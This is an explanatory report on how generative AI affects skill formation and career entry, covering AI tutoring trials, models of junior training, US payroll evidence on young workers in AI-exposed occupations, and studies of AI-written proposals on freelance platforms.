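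Even when people learn from AI, the less experienced may not learn the most. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Cruces and colleagues found a more hopeful result in Argentina, where less educated people who had used AI did slightly better on follow-up questions without it than those who had not. They still did worse than more educated AI users, and AI users did much better on these questions only if they had also put effort into the task themselves.

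### AI tutors and the cost of training

If AI could replace some of a human teacher's time, training would become cheaper, which would most help people without family money. The evidence so far is mixed. According to Contractor and Reyes, simply giving students more access to computers and the internet has not consistently improved their results. Programs that adapt lessons to each student's level, or that offer targeted practice with immediate feedback, have done better, particularly in mathematics.

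Generative AI can give each student individual explanations and answer their questions, but it can also do their work for them. Which it does depends partly on how the AI tutor is designed.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students. An ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised their scores by 48% on practice problems but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on the exam. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved on most measures, by 0.98 standard deviations.

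So AI could make some teaching cheaper, but access to it isn't enough. The tutor has to leave the work to the learner, who can often get the answer from an ordinary chatbot instead. Most of this research is on school subjects, where the material is written down. Junior lawyers and programmers have to learn much that is tacit, usually from a busy senior colleague.

### How juniors pay for their training

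Juniors rarely pay that colleague in cash. They pay with routine work, which is why automating it can cut off their training even if AI is an excellent teacher. Garicano and Rayo, and separately Ide, build their models on this bargain. A made-up example, with a billing rate in the range that Silicon Continent gives for law firms, shows how it can break down:

1. A junior lawyer costs a small firm $200,000 a year, of which $90,000 is pay and $110,000 is overheads and the time that partners spend teaching.
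2. The junior reviews contracts for 500 hours, which the firm bills at $500 an hour. This brings in $250,000, so the firm makes $50,000 while it trains the junior.
3. AI takes over 300 of those hours. The junior now brings in $100,000, and the firm loses $100,000 a year. The savings from AI don't make up for this, because the firm can have them without hiring the junior.
4. Two years of training would still be worthwhile for society. If it raises what the lawyer produces by $50,000 a year for 30 years, it yields $1.5 million, before allowing for interest, at a cost of $200,000.
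5. The firm can't recover its loss later, because a rival can hire the trained lawyer away. To break even now, it would have to cut the junior's pay by $100,000, which means that the junior would pay $10,000 a year to work there.
6. A junior without savings can't do that, so the firm doesn't hire one.

In Ide's model, this last obstacle makes the market automate too much. Novices start without wealth, and their pay can't fall far enough to cover the cost of teaching them. Ide also compares the resulting loss of US growth with other economists' forecasts of AI's productivity gains. In the scenario where AI automates 30% of entry-level work, slower growth cancels a one-time 7% gain within 20 years and leaves output about 14% below its no-AI level by 2100.

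Even if growth recovered after 20 years because firms invented new junior jobs, the knowledge lost in the meantime would cancel the one-time gain. But according to Ide, a tool that helps juniors avoid mistakes without replacing them raises output and keeps them learning.

Garicano and Rayo are less pessimistic. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) points out that training in Garicano and Rayo's model depends only on whether it benefits the senior and the junior involved. The outcome depends on whether a trained person produces more than Euler's number (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who can barely outperform AI.

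A simplified version of the bargain shows where this number comes from. In it, an apprentice works unpaid but can leave at any time and earn whatever they can produce. A fully trained person produces $300,000 a year, and everyone values money a year from now about 10% less than money today.

The senior has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. An apprentice with *T* years to go will stay only if they can't yet produce more than $300,000 × e^(−0.1*T*) a year, which is about $182,000 with five years left and $110,000 with ten. A longer apprenticeship gives the senior more years of free work, but the apprentice has to start out producing less. In today's money, the senior earns a total of *T* × $300,000 × e^(−0.1*T*), which is $0.91 million for five years, $1.10 million for ten and $1.00 million for fifteen. Ten years is the most profitable length, and the apprentice then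 starts out producing $300,000/e, or about $110,000, a year.

AI that can replace only people who produce less than $110,000 a year leaves this bargain alone, because the apprentice starts above that level anyway. If AI can replace people who produce more, the senior has to teach everything up to the new level at the start, for nothing, and has less left to sell:

| AI can replace people producing up to | Output of a fully trained person | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's profit |
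|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | $300,000 | 2.72 | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | 1.5 | 4 years | $0.81 million |
| $280,000 | $300,000 | 1.07 | 8 months | $0.19 million |
| $200,000 | $600,000 | 3 | 10 years | $2.21 million |

In the third row, hiring and settling in an apprentice might cost more than the senior earns, in which case training stops. In the last row, AI has also doubled what a trained person can produce, and training pays better than before.

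### Ways the bargain could survive

Shorter training is good for apprentices as long as somebody still offers it. In the second row of the table, an apprentice becomes fully productive after four years instead of ten. But the same change lowers the senior's profit, so the career could look more and more attractive to beginners until seniors stop offering training. Faster training also requires juniors to learn faster, and the programmers in the Trio trial who handed their work to the AI finished quickly but scored badly on the quiz.

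A rise in the value of expertise avoids this problem, but nobody knows how widespread that rise will be. Afrouzi and colleagues model an economy in which AI does entry-level tasks and also helps managers create new products, which create new entry-level tasks. If people can learn a lot on the job, the economy can settle into one of two patterns. In one, cheaper AI leads to more new tasks, more learning and more skilled managers, who create still more tasks. In the other, AI takes over entry-level work and people learn little. The outcome depends on what firms and workers expect from one another, so the model can't predict it.

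Juniors could also pay for their training openly. According to Kellogg Insight, they might agree to work for lower pay for some years after training, or the government might provide grants or loans. Silicon Continent points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training. If juniors had to pay with their own money, entry to the profession would depend on family money, as in Terviö's model of publishing.

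A firm can also help juniors learn by accepting worse work for a while. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that once AI covers the easy tasks, juniors can become experts only by doing the hard ones without help. Their mistakes then show up in the firm's work, and the firm bears the consequences. Few firms would accept this while rivals can hire the people they train. Payroll records already show less hiring of young workers in occupations strongly affected by AI, though economists disagree about the cause.

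### Easier entry and what it does to pay

So far, the skills a career requires have stayed the same. But if AI supplies part of the expertise, people may need less training to enter an occupation. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) studies how this would affect wages across US occupations. More people would qualify for skilled jobs, which pushes pay down, but each worker could also produce more, which tends to push pay up.

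For example, suppose AI lets each illustrator produce 20% more, and clients buy 2% more illustration whenever the price falls by 1%. If the number of illustrators grows by 10%, total output rises by 32%, and the price has to fall by about 13% for clients to buy it all. Each illustrator sells 20% more and earns about 4% more. If the number grows by 30%, the price falls by about 20% and each illustrator earns about 4% less. Illustrators break even when their number grows by 20%, the same as their productivity, and clients pay less per picture in all three cases.

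Hosseini and Lichtinger used AI models to rate how much expertise each of 19,265 work tasks in 923 occupations requires, with and without AI assistance. They used the ratings to estimate how many more people could do each job with AI and how much time it would save. The estimated time savings rise almost steadily with the expertise an occupation requires. The estimated number of newly qualified people also rises at first, but it drops sharply for the most demanding jobs because few people are close to qualifying for them, even with AI's help.

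The top occupations therefore become much more productive and face little new competition, so their wages rise most. Upper-middle occupations also become more productive, but many more people can enter them, which holds wages down. Wages in low-paid jobs rise a little as some workers leave for better ones. Overall, inequality between occupations increases. In a separate calculation that includes retraining time, easier entry alone reduces inequality by about 9%, and about 80% of that reduction occurs within nine years.

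Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of high wages (90th percentile) to low wages (10th percentile) falls by 24%, and average wages rise by 28%. When they account for less skilled workers' slower adoption of AI, the ratio falls by 15% and average wages barely rise. In their model, workers have several kinds of skill and AI makes tasks easier, which helps less skilled workers most. But people build skills by doing demanding work, so they build fewer when AI makes the work easier.

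The direction of the overall effect is still uncertain, because both results depend on AI models' estimates of how much AI will simplify each task, and small differences in method could reverse it. Both teams also study wages across the whole economy, not the spread of income among novelists or illustrators. Their economic models assume that people with the right skills can get work that pays for those skills, but in practice a newcomer first has to convince someone to hire them.

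## The first job: young workers in US payroll records

For programmers, accountants and many other professionals, a first job provides an income and most of their training. The most detailed evidence on whether AI is making that job harder to get comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that by June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with other occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the economy.

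### The records and the exposure scores

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at US firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with data for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that changes in ADP's customer list couldn't distort the results. That left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The sample includes few firms with under ten workers, and a larger share of its jobs are AI-exposed than in the country as a whole.

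To measure AI exposure, they ranked occupations and divided them into fifths, mainly using scores from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 rate how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and graphic designers and lawyers are in the next. Cleaners, plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed. Employers may not use AI in the ways these scores suggest.

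### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. The 19% follows from these two figures:

1. Take 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations. A fall of 11% leaves 890.
2. If their number had grown by 10% instead, there would be 1,100.
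3. 890 divided by 1,100 is 0.81, so employment is 19% below where it would have been.

About half of the shortfall is therefore an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that didn't happen.

The calculation also magnifies any movement between the two groups. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 in the others. If five of the 57 had taken jobs in the second group instead, the same calculation would give a shortfall of 18%, although just as many people would have work. In the actual data, the numbers changed to about 51 and 47, so total employment of this age group fell by only 2%. The 19% reflects how hard it has become to enter certain occupations more than how many young people are out of work. Someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a warehouse is employed, but still hasn't started a programming career.

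Older workers in the same occupations did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, so the occupations weren't shrinking. This growth and the small share of young workers explain why studies of total employment find so little effect. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks the same payroll data, 22- to 25-year-olds made up 7.4% of the workers in November 2022, so an 11% fall among the more exposed half of them lowers total employment by less than 0.5%.

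Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows a large decline in employment for software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest. Batycka (2026), citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index in *AI News*, puts the fall for the youngest group at nearly 20% since late 2022. But developers don't account for the overall gap, which hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations.

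Demand for developers may be recovering. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that online job postings grew faster for developers than for other occupations over the past year. The data cover developers at every level, so they don't show whether beginners are benefiting.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

An age group can shrink without any layoffs. Suppose a company employs 100 programmers aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and the company hires 25 new ones aged 22. If it starts hiring 22 a year instead and still lays nobody off, it will have 88 programmers in this age group after four years.

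The payroll records show this kind of decline. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed for all age groups. Among young workers, hiring slowed more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and departures slowed at least as much, so the gap can be explained by weaker hiring but not by departures.

Even without AI, a general hiring slowdown would also hurt people who haven't started work yet. It could hurt exposed occupations more, because many require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree.

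### Automating and complementary uses

How people use AI seems to matter too. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude as automation when the user hands over a whole task, and as complementary use when the user works through a task with Claude, learns from it or has it check their work.

Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with more automation. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds and 4 points lower for 26- to 30-year-olds, with little difference for older workers. Complementary use of AI had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

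This is the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a part, since a rise in interest rates would not obviously produce such a pattern, but it is still only a correlation. The index matches conversations to occupations by task, so a student's coding question counts towards software development. The occupations with the most complementary use include chief executives and registered nurses, whose work differs from that of accountants or receptionists in many other ways.

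### The study's own cautions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and they report several results that weaken the case for it.

Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was already falling relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 came later, so a return to normal can't explain them. AI could, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention remote work and the pandemic's disruption of education.

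The gap also depends on which differences between occupations they adjust for. The table shows how many percentage points less employment grew in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Adjusted for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
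| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for education cuts the gap by half or more, and what remains in the second column could easily be due to chance. If graduate jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as pandemic schooling, the lower figures are better estimates. But AI may be best at replacing the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the higher figures are better. The payroll data don't show which is right, but education is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because there is also a gap among occupations in which few workers have degrees.

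Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and those 2 points could be due to chance. The two sources give similar gaps for professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. The payroll result may therefore be a reasonable guide to office work, but it is a poor guide to the whole economy.

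Comparisons within firms, which check whether young people in exposed jobs happened to work for struggling companies, have become less certain. In the first version of the study, from August 2025, they showed a decline of about 11% for the most exposed fifth. The same method applied to the newer, improved data shows a 5% decline, which could be due to chance. For the second most exposed fifth, the decline is about 12%, slightly larger than in the first version.

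### Interest rates and remote work

The main rival explanation is that borrowing became more expensive. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate rise but before ChatGPT's release, so AI can hardly have been the cause of that initial fall.

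Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap, as the table shows. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. However, their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

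The reply is more convincing for recent years than for 2022 and 2023. With the broadest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. Some of the 19% is therefore probably not due to AI.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. It makes juniors harder to teach, and many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work could explain why juniors' share of hiring had fallen in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with payroll data and found that AI exposure predicted the fall but remote work did not. Lambert and Schindler identified juniors from online professional profiles and job titles, while the payroll study used age, so the two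 studies may cover different people.

### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

If AI is responsible, junior hiring should fall most at firms that use it. ADP's records can't show this because they don't identify the firms. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) tests it with LinkedIn résumés and job postings covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms.

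A firm counted as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of firms but employed about 16% of the workers. Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms. It then began to drop at the adopters and was about 9% lower, relative to the other firms, after six quarters. Senior employment showed no such break. As in the payroll data, the main cause of the junior decline was slower hiring. Adopters also increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs.

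This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations, because general changes in an industry should affect adopters and their competitors alike. But adopters are larger than other firms and may differ in ways the data don't capture. A 9% decline at adopters also doesn't mean 9% fewer junior jobs overall, since other firms may have hired some of the people adopters didn't hire.

The decline also began oddly early, within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If firms expected too much of AI, hiring could recover.

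In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same differences between age groups as in the US, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab. SIEPR reports that a large Danish study found that AI was changing how people spent their time at work but had not yet changed employment, hours or earnings. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to redesign the work, which may partly explain the contrast with the US. But if junior jobs decline equally at firms that do and don't promote AI, something else may be causing the decline at both.

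The evidence from France and Canada is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

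There is good evidence that fewer young people are starting work in occupations exposed to AI in the US, and reasonable evidence of the same in Denmark and France. The evidence that AI is the cause is weaker. AI probably explains part of the US decline since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Pay for those who get in

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that juniors' pay had fallen, as it might if employers wanted fewer of them. Young hires' starting base pay, adjusted for inflation, showed no clear relationship with AI exposure. People who stayed with the same employer got slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, so some cuts may not show up in these figures.

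*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) does find lower starting wages. Both findings could be right if firms have become choosier. Suppose a firm used to hire five strong beginners at $70,000 and five weaker ones at $50,000, an average of $60,000. It now hires only the strong beginners and pays them 5% less. Average starting pay rises to $66,500, although every beginner is worse off. Payroll records don't measure ability, so they can't rule this out.

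Pay may also adjust slowly because employers dislike cutting it, or it may be unable to fall far enough, as in Ide's model. In both cases firms hire fewer juniors instead of paying them less. Inequality among employees may then not rise, because the figures leave out people who never got a job.

### Whether the delay becomes permanent

Someone who misses a first job loses both the pay and the training. They also miss the start of a reputation, with a known employer on their résumé and a manager who can vouch for them. A person turned away at 22 may apply again at 24 with no more to show than before, while competing with newer graduates. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that early earnings strongly influence lifetime income.

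The blocked-route hypothesis predicts fewer openings for young workers and steady or rising employment for older workers. A long hiring slump would produce the same pattern, but it would be temporary. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they don't know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilize or reverse. The latest monthly figures don't resolve this either. According to ADP Research, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July it was 3% lower, the 34th consecutive month of decline, Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*.

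The gap was smaller for slightly older workers. People aged 26 to 30 in June 2026 were roughly 22 to 26 when ChatGPT came out. Their employment grew about 5 to 7 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, compared with 18 to 19 points for the younger group. But many of them had found their first job before hiring slowed, so the smaller gap doesn't show that people who missed out on a first job have caught up.

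By the end of 2031, it should be clearer whether the young workers missing from exposed occupations were only starting later. Everyone aged 26 to 30 will by then have turned 22 after ChatGPT's release. If exposed occupations employ about as many of them as earlier trends would suggest, most of the missing workers will have been delayed. If the shortfall has persisted into this age group, the loss is lasting, unless AI has by then begun to replace experienced workers too.

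To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow individuals. Payroll records are poorly suited to this because people drop out of them when they move to a firm that isn't an ADP customer, become freelancers or lose their jobs. Tax records linked to education records would cover more of these people. Researchers could then compare people who graduated after 2022 with earlier graduates in the same subjects, looking at their occupations and earnings at age 30. They could also see who gets hired if junior hiring recovers. If employers mainly hire new graduates, the employment figures could recover even though a group of earlier graduates never started their careers.

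## The first client: job applications on Freelancer.com

A new freelancer needs a client willing to try someone without a record, rather than an employer offering a permanent job. Online platforms make this step unusually easy to study because they store every application, price and review. Their records also cover the period when AI made writing a good application almost effortless.

### What a first review is worth

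In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) measured the value of a work record by giving one to people chosen at random. In 2010, on oDesk, a freelance platform that later became part of Upwork, Pallais invited data-entry workers who charged $3 an hour or less to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet. Pallais hired 952 of the 3,767 applicants at random and publicly rated those who did the work from one to five, based on measures such as speed, accuracy and punctuality.

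Pallais hired some of the applicants who had never had a job on oDesk and gave them an ordinary review. In the next two months, 30% of them found work there, compared with 12% of those Pallais didn't hire. Average earnings, counting people who earned nothing, were $27 for those Pallais hired and $10 for the rest. For workers who already had a record, one more ordinary review made no clear difference.

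The benefit seems to have come from the review. Other clients could see the hire more than a week before they could see the rating. During the first week, the hired workers got no more jobs from other clients than the rest did, but they got more as soon as the ratings appeared. The job was also too short to teach them much.

Ordinary reviews on oDesk were short and nearly always positive, and 64% of low-wage data-entry workers had a perfect rating. Pallais therefore gave some workers a more informative comment covering their speed, accuracy and punctuality. Experienced workers in this group earned an average of $187 over the next two months, compared with $101 for those with an ordinary review. But a comment revealing that a worker had missed the deadline lowered that worker's earnings by about $35.

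Pallais spent about $17 to hire each worker, and being hired raised the worker's later earnings by about $20 after two months and $66 after six. As in Terviö's model of publishing, clients had little reason to make this investment themselves, and newcomers couldn't pay for a trial because oDesk didn't allow negative wages.

### Putting a price on a tailored application

Before getting a first review, newcomers stand out mainly by writing a good application. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how much this helped on Freelancer.com, one of the largest freelance platforms. They collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. An applicant names a price, called a bid, and writes a short proposal. The client sees both, along with the applicant's country, ratings and past reviews.

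Galdin and Silbert had a language model give each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions concern tailoring, such as whether the applicant has read the details of the job and understands its goal. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring points count double, and the total is rescaled to a 0–18 scale, so a well-written proposal with no tailoring can score at most about 5. A proposal that is almost identical to another by the same person gets no tailoring points. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

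Effort is measured as the time between an applicant's first opening the job post and submitting the proposal, based on click data. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. The measure is rough because some people read faster than others and about 30% of applications lacked a usable time measurement.

Before ChatGPT, three findings suggested that proposals worked as a signal:

- When the same person spent longer on an application, the proposal was usually more tailored.
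- Among those who got the job, people who had spent longer on the application were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.
- Clients, who couldn't see the time spent, preferred tailored proposals.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how a proposal's score and the bid each affected the chance of winning. All else equal, a score one standard deviation higher, or about three points, helped as much as lowering the bid by $26.

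In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave paying members a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, scoring one standard deviation higher was worth only $15, or $11 after accounting for use of the tool.

Scores were more spread out than before, so proposals hadn't all become alike. But a higher score no longer predicted a five-star result. Time spent on the application still did, though clients could no longer detect it. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer even scored slightly lower.

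The timing suggests that AI was responsible. Before ChatGPT, a proposal scoring three points higher had a 30% to 40% better chance of success. This advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool.

### A simulated market without proposals

These comparisons don't show who loses work when proposals stop being informative, because AI may have changed the jobs and the workers at the same time. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the proposals from it. It works as follows:

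1. Workers know their own ability and the lowest payment they would accept, and clients know neither. Each worker chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. As in Spence's theory, effort costs able workers less.
2. The client considers about 12 applications and weighs price, apparent ability and visible traits such as reputation. The client then picks the best or hires nobody.
3. A worker's bid reveals the lowest payment they would accept. Suppose someone bids $100 and has a 5% chance of winning, and each extra dollar would cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Asking for a dollar more gains 5 cents on average but loses 0.1% of the profit. These balance when the profit is $50, so the lowest acceptable payment must be $50.
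4. The worker's effort reveals their ability. If another minute on the proposal would add 0.1 percentage points to this worker's chance, it is worth 5 cents. Someone who stops there must find the extra minute too costly, while someone who keeps going finds it cheaper, and the model treats that person as more able.
5. Clients' actual choices then show how much they will pay for ability. One standard deviation is worth about $52 to them.
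6. Finally, the proposals disappear. Workers compete only on price, and clients assume that each applicant has the average ability of people with the same visible traits.

In the simulated market, clients hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103. Workers as a group are about 4% worse off, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. Clients are very slightly better off, because lower prices make up for the less able workers they hire.

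Able workers lose partly because they can't cut their bids as far when price matters more. They tend to need higher pay, perhaps because they have better alternatives. Those who are both very able and very expensive lose the most, with 24% fewer hires.

These results come from a simulation estimated entirely on pre-ChatGPT data. Nobody has observed a market in which proposals are worthless and nothing else has changed. In the real market of 2024, clients still paid something extra for tailored proposals, so the actual losses from this cause may have been smaller. The simulation also relies on an indirect measure of ability, inferred from how people behaved when applying. Workers with higher estimated ability were more likely to finish their jobs with five stars, which gives the measure some support.

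Clients in the simulation can't recover the lost information from workers' profiles. Reputation on the platform, country and how soon a person applied together explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Reputation can still be useful, because the 3% refers only to the kind of ability that proposals revealed, and a track record can show other things, such as reliability. In the real data, workers with better reputations were more likely to get five stars both before and after ChatGPT.

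### Other tests of AI-written applications

A second team studied the platform's AI tool more directly in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), analysing 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many important words a proposal shared with the job post. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the client weakened by 51%, and the link with getting the job weakened by 79%. The first study measured tailoring differently and reached the same conclusion.

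Cui and colleagues also compared workers whose membership included the tool with those whose membership didn't. Using the tool made proposals much more tailored, especially for people who had previously written generic ones. It also seems to have raised their chance of a reply by about half, from a base of 7%, although this estimate is imprecise. The advantage faded after two months, perhaps because clients had learned to recognize or discount such proposals. An advantage for early users doesn't mean that AI helps newcomers in general.

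Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI-assisted proposals within a minute of clicking the tool. But when the same worker spent about three and a half minutes longer on a draft, their chance of getting the job was higher by about half the average hiring rate. The editing may not have caused the success, because people may edit most carefully when a job suits them.

Freelancer.com's clients couldn't see who had used AI. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested what happens when evaluators do know. In 2023 they asked 343 people to write pitches for either a job or a business idea. Everyone wrote for a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. People with relevant hiring or investing experience then judged whether each writer had a background in the field. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4%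 to 9% and made them 6% to 9% more willing to pay for a further check, such as a background investigation.

AI can also make people easier to tell apart. Suppose an expert's unaided pitch rates 7 out of 10 and a novice's rates 5. If AI adds one point for the expert and three for the novice, both rate 8 and the evaluator can't tell them apart. If AI adds three for the expert and one for the novice, they rate 10 and 6, and the expert is easier to spot than before. Cowgill and colleagues found that among writers from countries where English isn't a main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately. An able newcomer who struggles with English might therefore gain from AI even when applicants on average become harder to judge.

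Two field experiments on cover letters in *Labor market signals* (Tilburg University, 2026) suggest that better writing may not help applicants. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but this didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters pay little attention to. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

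### Do clients fall back on track records?

If clients can't trust applications, the obvious prediction is that they will rely more on past work, which would favour incumbents. Galdin and Silbert provide the strongest evidence for the first half of this prediction. The table shows how large a cut in the bid would have helped an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in each feature:

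| Feature of the application | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring of the proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Reputation score on the platform | $28 | $46 |

Reputation and tailoring were worth about the same before ChatGPT, but by 2024 reputation was worth about three times as much. Cui and colleagues found a much smaller shift. A worker's rank by past reviews became about 5% more strongly linked to getting an interview, but no more strongly linked to getting the job. Their data end five months after the tool arrived, so clients may not have finished adjusting. They also compared each worker with themselves at other times, which removes lasting differences between people.

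But reputation may have come to matter more because clients received more applications, rather than because proposals became less informative. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and Freelancer.com lists applicants mainly in order of reputation. A client who reads only the first 15 or so will favour people with good records even if proposals are as informative as ever. On Upwork, clients seem to have given ratings less weight since ChatGPT, so the shift on Freelancer.com may not be general.

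The second half of the prediction, that incumbents win work at newcomers' expense, has less support. In the simulation, clients hire people with no record about 7% less often and people with high reputations about 2% more often. These changes are much smaller than the shift in hiring between more and less able workers. One reason is that, within each group of workers from the same region who applied equally quickly, newcomers had higher average ability by the model's measure than people with the best reputations. A client who knew these averages would have no reason to avoid newcomers because of their ability. The simulation may still understate the shift toward incumbents, because it keeps clients' direct preference for reputation fixed, while in the real market reputation came to matter more.

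Clients also kept considering newcomers. People with no record sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, and their share of the applications that clients probably looked at rose from 8% to 15%. These figures don't measure how many jobs newcomers won, which is what the prediction is about.

A first client has also become harder to find because the number of applications per job doubled while clients hired about as often as before. The average application's chance of success fell by 55%, so someone who would once have needed 50 applications to get a job would now need about 110. In 2023, Freelancer.com let free members send six applications a month, so sending 110 would take about a year and a half. A membership allowing 100 a month cost $8.95, which is little for an established programmer but more than some beginners can spare. Established freelancers face the same odds on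 each application, but they have earlier clients who may come back.

This evidence partly supports the blocked-route hypothesis. Applications have become a worse way for able strangers to prove themselves, and records count for more on this platform. But the people most clearly at risk are able workers whose profiles don't show their ability, including some who have been on the platform for years.

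### What could replace the application

Clients could test applicants instead of relying on written applications. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests for more valuable jobs. Galdin also proposes a short contract for the first 10% of the work before the client commits to the rest.

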